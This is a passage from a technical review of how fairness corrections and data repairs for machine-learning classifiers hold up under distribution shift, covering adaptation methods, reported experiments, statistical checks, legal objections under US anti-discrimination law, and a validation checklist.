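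To reduce the gap, Schumann and colleagues train a classifier with two penalties. One makes predictions for low-income people similar across the groups, and the other makes them similar across the domains. Both penalties used the maximum mean discrepancy in the experiments. The method needs some target records with both labels and protected attributes.

In the tests on real data, which used the Adult and COMPAS datasets, the researchers treated a correction for sex as the source and a correction for race as the target, or the reverse. These tests did not involve two populations. The table shows the gap in false positive rates, in percentage points, with 1,000 source records and 50 target records from each group.

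| Correction moved | Source penalty only | Target penalty only | Both | Both, plus alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex to race | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Adult, race to sex | 6.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| COMPAS, sex to race | 2.7 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| COMPAS, race to sex | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

Across these four cases and four sizes of target sample, from 50 to 1,000 per group, alignment gave the smallest gap in 13 of 16 comparisons. On the Adult data its advantage disappeared with 1,000 target records, where correcting the target directly worked as well. Each figure is the smallest gap the method reached on the target as the penalty weights varied, so an analyst choosing the weights without target labels would probably do worse. Schumann and colleagues also found that a correction for sex alone reduced the gap for race. They note that two earlier studies, both using the Adult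 data, disagreed about whether fairness transfers.

A later bound, from the 2022 paper *Fairness transferability subject to bounded distribution shift*, covers other definitions of fairness. The paper measures the shift separately for each group and collects the results in a list $B$. According to the seminar slides *Fairness transferability Bounded shift* (2023), the theorem considers the worst disparity that any shift of a given size could cause. If that disparity grows at a rate of at most $L$ as the shift grows from zero to $B$, then $\Delta_t\le\Delta_s+L\cdot B$. The main difficulty is then finding $L$, which requires assumptions about the kind of shift.

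### Aligning inputs and protected attributes

*Joint Transfer of Model Knowledge and Fairness Over Domains Using Wasserstein Distance* (2020) is the paper closest to JDOT in its tools. Its method starts from a domain where all the information is available and controls the Wasserstein distances between the relevant distributions to produce one model for two datasets with different protected attributes. The theory covers both accuracy and fairness, and in the experiments the model made the target predictions fairer with reasonable accuracy. Like Schumann and colleagues' method, this one transfers a classifier and does not change the data.

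Stan and Rostami (2023), in *Preserving Fairness in AI under Domain Shift*, drop the need for target labels but require the protected attribute of every target record. Their network has an encoder, which turns a record into a list of numbers, and a classifier that makes the decision from those numbers. Training goes as follows:

1. Train the encoder and the classifier on labelled source records.
2. Train an adversary, a second classifier, to predict the protected attribute from the encoder's output.
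3. Hold the adversary fixed and change the encoder so that the adversary does badly.
4. Change the encoder to bring its outputs for source and target records closer together.
5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the target records.

Step 4 uses the sliced Wasserstein distance. It projects both sets of outputs onto several random lines, finds the Wasserstein distance on each line by sorting, and averages the results. This takes much less computation than solving a full transport problem, but it ignores outcomes when matching the encoder's outputs, much like the methods before JDOT that transported only inputs.

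Most tests of fairness methods split a dataset at random, so both parts have the same distribution. Stan and Rostami chose splits that make the parts differ. In one split of the Adult data, the source is white people with more than 12 years of education and the target is non-white people with fewer than 12. They used three such splits for each of three datasets, with sex as the protected attribute, and averaged seven runs. The table gives accuracy averaged over the two outcome classes, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The gap is the difference between the two sexes' rates of favourable predictions, in percentage points.

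| Split | Ordinary classifier: accuracy | Gap | Adapted fair classifier: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by race and education | 63% | 34 | 62% | 1 |
| Adult, by race and age | 60% | 24 | 62% | 0 |
| Adult, by age and education | 59% | 90 | 52% | 1 |
| COMPAS, first split | 54% | 29 | 53% | 0 |
| COMPAS, second split | 49% | 33 | 65% | 15 |
| COMPAS, third split | 57% | 100 | 50% | 100 |
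| German credit, first split | 67% | 9 | 62% | 1 |
| German credit, second split | 58% | 7 | 58% | 2 |
| German credit, third split | 56% | 35 | 55% | 1 |

The method reduced the gap to 2 points or less on seven of the nine splits. Several of these results are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone also has no gap. On the third Adult split, accuracy was 52 per cent, so the predictions contain almost no information about income.

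The method failed completely on the third COMPAS split. The gap was 100 points, meaning that everyone of one sex received one prediction and everyone of the other sex received the opposite. Stan and Rostami attribute this to the split being the smallest in the study, with too few records to align the distributions.

Unequal class frequencies limit the method too. In the first Adult split, 47 per cent of people in the source and 9 per cent in the target have high incomes. If the encoder mapped both domains to the same distribution, the classifier would predict a high income for the same share of each. By the counting argument used earlier for JDOT, its source and target error rates would then add up to at least 38 per cent.

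### Criteria that survive a change in class proportions

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study label shift that differs between groups. For instance, a disease may become more common in one group while its symptoms stay the same. Formally, $P(Y\mid S)$ changes while $P(X\mid Y,S)$ stays fixed.

Suppose a classifier has an 80 per cent true positive rate and a 20 per cent false positive rate in both groups, and the share of qualified people in group 0 falls from 50 to 30 per cent.

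| | Group 0 before | Group 1 before | Group 0 after | Group 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 50% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Selected | 50% | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| Qualified among the selected | 80% | 80% | 63% | 80% |

Before the change, the classifier satisfies three criteria: equalized odds, demographic parity and predictive parity, which requires the selected people in each group to be equally likely to be qualified. Afterwards only equalized odds holds. Both error rates depend on how the features look among qualified people and among unqualified people, and neither has changed. The selection rate mixes the two,

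$$\text{selected}=\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of qualified people and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. A 20-point fall in $\pi$ therefore lowers the selection rate by $20\times(0.8-0.2)=12$ points. The ratio of selection rates is now 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule.

Demographic parity still holds only if the change in $\pi$ multiplied by $\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$ is the same in both groups. Asiaee and Aryan also list the case where $\pi$ changes by the same proportion in each group, but this preserves parity only if the groups have equal false positive rates. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and the true and false positive rates are 90 and 10 per cent in group 0 and 70 and 30 per cent in group 1. Both groups then have a selection rate of 50 per cent. If the share of qualified people halves in both groups, the selection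 rates become 30 and 40 per cent.

The same kind of shift can produce the reversed gap from the opening example. Suppose qualified people average 70 on the test and unqualified people average 30, whichever group they belong to. If 25 per cent of group 0 and 50 per cent of group 1 are qualified, the group averages are 40 and 50. If the qualified share of group 0 then rises to 37.5 per cent, its average rises to 45, and a repair designed for the old data overcorrects.

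Holding an unprotected attribute fixed gives some protection against this. Langbridge and colleagues design a separate correction for each level of education, so their repair still works if graduates become more common in one group, but only if the features of graduates and of non-graduates within each group are distributed as before. The reasoning is the same as for equalized odds, with education in place of the outcome.

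For analysts who need demographic parity, Asiaee and Aryan propose a correction that uses no target labels, but it does use the protected attribute of each target record:

1. Estimate the share of qualified people in each target group. One way is to solve the selection formula for $\pi$. In the table, $(0.38-0.2)/(0.8-0.2)=0.3$, the correct share.
2. Adjust each predicted probability to the new share by Bayes' rule. For group 0 in the table, a prediction of 50 per cent becomes 30 per cent.
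3. Choose a threshold for each group that gives all groups the same selection rate, and pick the common rate with the lowest estimated error.

On simulated data in which the two groups' shares of qualified people were swapped, this reduced the gap in selection rates from 10.6 to 2.0 points and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Setting equal selection rates without step 2 reduced the gap nearly as much, to 2.3 points. Error rates had stayed close to equal after the shift, but the correction widened the gap between them from 3 to about 15 points. On three resampled versions of the Adult data, the gap in selection rates fell from between 15 and 22 points to 1.3 or less, and accuracy fell by 0.5 points in the mildest case.

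The researchers made these shifts by resampling, so the distribution within each class and group stayed fixed. The experiments confirm the mathematics, but they do not show how often real populations change in this way. A predictor that satisfies equalized odds may stop doing so under covariate shift, because a change in the inputs usually changes the distribution of features among qualified people. *Robust Fairness Under Covariate Shift* looks for a predictor that performs well in the worst case consistent with such a shift.

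### Moving a repair is different from moving a classifier

Each adaptation method in this section produces one classifier for one decision, whereas a data repair is meant to serve any later model. The two approaches also need different information.

| | Labels in the second dataset | Protected attributes in the second dataset | What moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive repair | Not used | Every record | A change to the data |
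| Schumann and colleagues | A small sample | A small sample | A classifier |
| Stan and Rostami | None | Every record | A classifier |
| Asiaee and Aryan | None | Every record | A classifier and its thresholds |
| Leteno and colleagues | Every training record | None | A model of the attribute |

An analyst whose archive records neither the outcome nor $S$ cannot use any of these methods without modifying them. If the analyst knows $S$ for a large enough random sample of the archive, they can avoid the reversed gap by designing a new repair on that sample.

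Even where classifiers transfer well, a repair may not transfer as well, because a classifier can stay fair by ignoring the features that have shifted, while a repair has to correct every feature that a later model might use. The tests of the archive repair, the smooth map and the group-blind map each drew both sets of records from the same dataset or simulation. The two sets may have differed in Langbridge and colleagues' Adult experiment, but nobody controlled the difference.

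Privacy rules can make either kind of correction harder to update. The AI Act's deletion rule, for example, may leave a provider unable to retrain from the original records. Baharlouei and Ahmadi's *Sparse Parameter Adaptation for Fair Model Transfer Across Domains* presents a way to adapt a fair classifier without its training data, using a small amount of unlabelled target data and a penalty that favours changing few of the model's parameters.

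### Evidence from new years, new images and new domains

Most evidence from real populations concerns classifiers that were not adapted to the second population. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* uses demographic and income data for US states from 2014 and 2018. For a hypothetical classifier trained on the 2014 data and left unchanged, the changes in the population over those four years may both increase fairness violations and reduce accuracy.

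Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Face4FairShifts*, tested fairness under a larger change. Their dataset has 100,000 face images in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The task is to predict whether the person is elderly, with gender or race as the protected attribute. They evaluated six methods designed to stay fair on unseen domains. Each time, they trained on three styles and tested on the fourth.

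With gender as the protected attribute, the average gap in favourable predictions was between 12 and 16 points for all six methods, and accuracy was between 75 and 82 per cent. With race, the gap was between 16 and 18 points. When the researchers ignored style and tested five ordinary fairness methods on the whole dataset, the gaps were 7 to 9 points for gender and 14 to 16 for race. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a new style adds more unfairness for gender than for race, where the gaps were already large without any shift. The styles come from different collections, so they differ in who appears in them as well as in how the faces look.

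*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applies one correction in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to farm lending. The correction leaves the model unchanged and sets a separate decision threshold for each group. Narla fitted new thresholds in every domain, so the study shows whether the method works in different domains, but not whether thresholds fitted in one domain work in another.

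Even with refitting, results varied. The method narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of 14 model-domain pairs where the gap started above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of 4 where it started below 5. In farm lending, one model's gap rose from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Two of the eight evaluations use the same law school data, and counting that data once changes the 9 of 14 to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which evaluation is kept. For one domain, Narla replaces the older Adult records with Folktables, census survey data from all fifty states. Narla pools the states into one sample, so the results do not show whether thresholds from one state would work in another.

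A correction could also even out prediction rates across groups but leave them too high overall. On consumer loans, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income quarter as for the highest. The correction brought this ratio to 0.97, but the model then predicted default for about 40 per cent of borrowers in every income group, when the actual default rate was 20 per cent.

Some failures came from small groups. The criminal justice test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the gap between the most and least favoured groups depended on them. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 test records, 13 of the 14 large gaps shrank.

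The other failures show that a correction can fail even when the population stays the same. Narla chose the thresholds on the same records used to train the models. A random forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so its scores on them were a poor guide to its scores on new records. On student grades, the random forest's gap rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points after the correction. With thresholds chosen on records kept out of training, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

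## Checking a repair before the data are used

Narla's student-grade results show why an analyst should test a correction on records that were not used to design it. A data repair needs further testing, because the usual check, a low dependence measure $E$ for each feature, can miss differences between groups that a later model could use.

### Test the features together

The extreme case is the earlier example with group 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and group 1 at (0, 1) and (1, 0). $E$ is zero for each feature, but a rule that selects everyone whose two values are equal picks all of group 0 and nobody from group 1.

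A milder version of this appears in real data. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) designed a rule for assigning unemployed people in Switzerland to training programmes, based on age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree. Sex and nationality together defined four protected groups. The researchers adjusted each feature separately so that its distribution was the same in every group, then learned a decision tree from the adjusted features.

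Cramér's V measures the remaining dependence, from 0 (the programme has nothing to do with the group) to 1 (complete association). On nearly 12,000 people kept out of the design, the adjustment reduced it from 0.266 to 0.089, though a statistical test still firmly rejected independence. With only two groups of equal size, those values would mean gaps of about 17 and 6 percentage points in the share sent on vocational courses. For the caseworkers' actual assignments, V was 0.065. The adjustment had almost no effect on expected employment, which stayed at 17.88 months out of 31.

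A chained adjustment can remove this kind of dependence. It repairs the second feature within each group, then repairs the first feature separately among people with the same value of the second. In the corner example, the second feature already matches. Among people with a 0 on it, the first feature is 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, so both move to 0.5. The same happens among people with a 1, which makes the groups identical. Bearth and colleagues rejected this method because the conditional distributions are very hard to estimate. Five features cut into five bands each have 3,125 combinations, and Langbridge and colleagues' simulation had only 500 research records.

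Estimating $E$ for all the features at once is limited by the same shortage of data. *Practical Approaches for Fair Learning with Multitype and Multivariate Sensitive Attributes* (2022) notes that fairness measures based on kernel density estimates do not scale to higher dimensions. Training a classifier to predict $S$ from all the repaired features is easier. Feldman and colleagues judge the classifier by its balanced error rate, the average of the two groups' misclassification rates, which is 50 per cent when the features contain no information about $S$.

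They also worked out how close to 50 per cent is close enough. By the earlier bound, a rule that selects a share $\beta$ of group 0 can fail the four-fifths rule only if the total variation distance between the groups is more than $\beta/4$. Some classifier then has a balanced error below

$$\tfrac12-\tfrac{\beta}{8}.$$

If no classifier can get below that limit, no rule with that selection rate can fail. The limit is 46.25 per cent when the selection rate $\beta$ is 30 per cent and 49.4 per cent when it is 5 per cent, so the repair must be almost perfect when favourable decisions are rare. The test also needs many records. With 250 held-out records per group, the measured error has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is barely small enough to distinguish 46 per cent from 50.

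The result also depends on the classifier. On the corner example, logistic regression gets only 50 per cent of records right, which looks like a perfect repair, but a nearest-neighbour classifier gets every record right. An analyst should try several flexible classifiers and use the lowest error any of them reaches on held-out records. Because Langbridge and colleagues' repair aims at independence only within each level of $U$, the analyst should run the test separately at each level.

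Combinations of protected attributes need the same care. A model's decisions could be unrelated to sex and unrelated to ethnicity but still disadvantage women of one ethnicity. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) gives an example of a variable that two others determine jointly, and adds a term to its fairness penalty to detect such cases. Repairing for both attributes at once need not reduce accuracy much more than repairing for one. On the Adult data, Feldman and colleagues found that a joint repair for gender and race lowered accuracy about as much as the more damaging of the two single repairs.

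### Calibrate the dependence measure

Langbridge and colleagues report values of $E$ between 6.3 and 7.5 for the unrepaired features in their 2024 simulation, but the formula gives 0.5 for groups one standard deviation apart. Either the groups were further apart than described or the estimator inflated $E$.

Normal distributions would need means 3.5 to 3.9 standard deviations apart to reach the reported values. The paper calls the groups "well separated", although two normal curves one standard deviation apart share 62 per cent of their area. There is also direct evidence of estimation error, because $E$ for the first feature was 1.2 higher in the research data than in the archive, though both came from the same population. The research figure varied by about 1.4 from run to run, so its average over 200 runs is accurate to about 0.1. The difference is therefore too large to be due to chance,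 but the smaller size of the research samples can explain it.

The paper does not state how it estimated the densities in $E$, and minor choices can matter a great deal. Suppose the analyst sorts values into bands, and one band contains 10 per cent of group 1 but nobody from the group 0 sample. The formula would divide by zero, so a program typically replaces the zero with a tiny number. If that number is $10^{-10}$, the band adds

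$$\tfrac12\times0.1\times\ln\frac{0.1}{10^{-10}}\approx1.04$$

to $E$. If it is $10^{-4}$, the band adds 0.35. Neither figure says much about how different the groups really are, and a few such bands could outweigh the true value of 0.5.

This error affects the size of the improvement as well as the starting value. The repair reduced the first feature's measured $E$ in the archive from 6.28 to 0.39, a drop of 94 per cent. If the true starting value was 0.5 and the 0.39 was accurate, the reduction was only about a fifth. The estimate after repair is probably inflated too, but the published figures don't show by how much. Values of $E$ are therefore comparable only within one study, with one estimator and similar group sizes. The follow-up paper uses the ratio of $E$ after repair to $E$ before it, which cancels the error only if the estimator inflates both values by the same factor.

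Two reference points make a value of $E$ easier to interpret. The analyst can shuffle the values of $S$ among people with the same $U$ and compute $E$ again. Shuffling removes any real dependence, so the remaining value is the estimator's error. If the repaired dataset gives about the same value, it has no dependence that this measure can detect. The analyst can also simulate two normal groups with a known gap and the same sizes as the real groups, then check whether the estimator matches the formula.

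### Two people with the same record

The grid-based repair draws repaired values at random, so it can violate individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes. In the earlier example, an applicant in group 0 who scored 43 had a 15 per cent chance of receiving a repaired score of 60 and otherwise received 50 or less. With a pass mark of 55, two such applicants would get different decisions 26 per cent of the time.

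The finer grids that Langbridge and colleagues suggest should reduce the problem. On a 250-point grid from 0 to 100, neighbouring points are 0.4 apart, so the draw would usually matter only for applicants within a point or so of the pass mark. They have not tested this. $E$ can't be used to tell when the grid is fine enough for individuals, because in their simulation it stopped improving at a spacing equivalent to two points on this kind of test.

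A finer grid does not help with a feature that takes only two values. Suppose 70 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of an equally large group have a degree. To bring both groups to 60 per cent, a repair must delete the degree from the records of one in seven graduates in the first group and add a degree to the records of one in five non-graduates in the second. If the repair treated people in the same group with the same record alike, it could equalise the groups only by giving everybody the same value. Bearth and colleagues use random draws for such tied values and warn that assignments may differ slightly each time someone runs the rule.

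Storing each person's random draw at least keeps their result the same on a rerun. An analyst can check how much the randomness matters by repeating the whole repair with new draws, say 20 times, and counting the people whose final decision changes. If a large share are affected, De-Diego and colleagues' smooth map avoids the draws, but it matches the groups less exactly when many values are tied.

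### Repaired training data and unrepaired inputs

An employer might train a model on a repaired archive and then give the model applicants' unrepaired records. In the earlier example, test scores average 50 in group 0 and 60 in group 1, with a standard deviation of 10. The repair brings both averages to 55, and the model learns to pass everyone above 55. On unrepaired scores, it passes 31 per cent of group 0 and 69 per cent of group 1. If the employer had also repaired the applicants' scores, half of each group would have passed.

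Repairing only the training data can still help somewhat when there are several features. Suppose past managers favoured group 1, and membership of a certain club predicts their decisions only because it reveals the group. After a successful repair, membership no longer predicts the decisions, so the model learns to ignore it, and membership doesn't affect its predictions on original records. A feature that also predicts the outcome within each group, such as the test score here, keeps its weight, so the gap between groups returns when the model is applied to original records.

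Repairing the training records creates a domain shift between them and the original inputs. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, assume that whoever uses a model also applies the repair to new inputs, and compare this step to overcoming covariate shift in domain adaptation. Their repair takes each person's protected attribute as an input. This is awkward for their intended use, in which a data manager gives repaired data to outside users who train their own models, because those users would also need the repair map and each applicant's protected attribute.

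Del Barrio and colleagues repaired only the test records, and De-Diego and colleagues repaired both the training and test records. Neither result shows what happens when only the training data are repaired, so an analyst should test a repair the way they plan to use it.

Adding new columns can also undo a repair. Sohn and colleagues show that their guarantee can still hold when users build extra features from the repaired ones, provided the method allowed for the more flexible models these features make possible. The guarantee does not cover data from other sources. If someone adds the original postcodes to a repaired archive, a model can again infer the group from them.

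### The disparate-treatment objection

Repairing inputs at the moment of decision means treating people differently according to their group. Bearth and colleagues show this by translating their rule back into the original features, which turns the single tree learned from adjusted data into a separate tree for each group, with different thresholds. In the test-score example, a common pass mark of 55 on repaired scores is the same as a pass mark on the original scores of 50 for group 0 and 60 for group 1, so an applicant with an original score of 55 would pass in group 0 but fail in group 1.

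American law calls a decision based explicitly on a protected characteristic disparate treatment, but Langbridge and colleagues use the term for a statistical difference in outcomes between groups with the same $U$. A repair can remove that difference and still be disparate treatment in the legal sense. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting job test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Feldman and colleagues see a circularity in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, where the employer's response to disparate impact was itself unlawful, and say that any repair has to address this problem.

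The main reply is that equal scores may not mean equal ability. If a test understates the ability of everyone in group 0 by 5 points and overstates that of group 1 by 5, a person from group 0 who scored 50 is as able as one from group 1 who scored 60. Equally able people are then treated alike only if the scores are corrected. This argument depends on evidence of test bias beyond a gap between the groups, because the gap could also reflect a real difference in preparation, and neither $E$ nor the coupling can distinguish bias from a real difference.

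There is also a narrower legal reply. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court allowed an employer to take race into account to avoid disparate impact if it has a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable. The Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. Repairing an archive before training looks more like designing a test than like changing an applicant's result, especially if the finished model never receives $S$. It is uncertain whether a court would accept the comparison. But the repair that is easier to defend left the gap at 31 against 69 per cent.

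An organisation can avoid using $S$ on individuals by applying a group-blind map, which loses much more information, or by grouping people by something unprotected. Feldman and colleagues cite the Texas law under which the state university admitted the top ten per cent of every high school class. The law ranked students within their schools, and because school is correlated with race, it also changed the racial mix of those admitted. Such a rule works only where the unprotected grouping follows the protected one closely.

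### A checklist

1. **Group predictability.** Train several flexible classifiers to predict $S$ from all the repaired features, within each level of $U$. This catches differences in how features combine. The shuffled data provide a baseline here too.
2. **Accuracy and damage.** Train the same models on original and repaired records, compare their errors for each group, and measure damage. This catches a repair that removes dependence by erasing useful information. One model is not enough if the data will serve many. Sohn and colleagues tried five kinds, and one competing repair that worked well with two of them failed badly with a nearest-neighbour model.
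3. **A held-out archive sample with known attributes.** Collect $S$ for a random sample of the archive that played no part in the design, and compare the groups after repair. This catches wrong estimates of $S$ and differences between the research data and the archive. With 200 people per group, the gap in pass rates has a standard error of at most about 5 points. That is enough to find a gap of 20 points in the wrong direction but not one of 5.
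4. **Values outside the research range.** Count them separately for each group and feature. If a group has 500 research records and has not changed, about one new value in 250 should fall outside. A share of 3 per cent would suggest that the group has drifted or that the research sample was unrepresentative. The count also shows how often the repair is relying on an extra rule.
5. **Drift.** Compare the distribution of new records with the research data at regular intervals, within each level of $U$. This needs no protected attributes, but it can miss changes that cancel out between groups, so the analyst should also collect a fresh sample with $S$ from time to time and repeat the third check.
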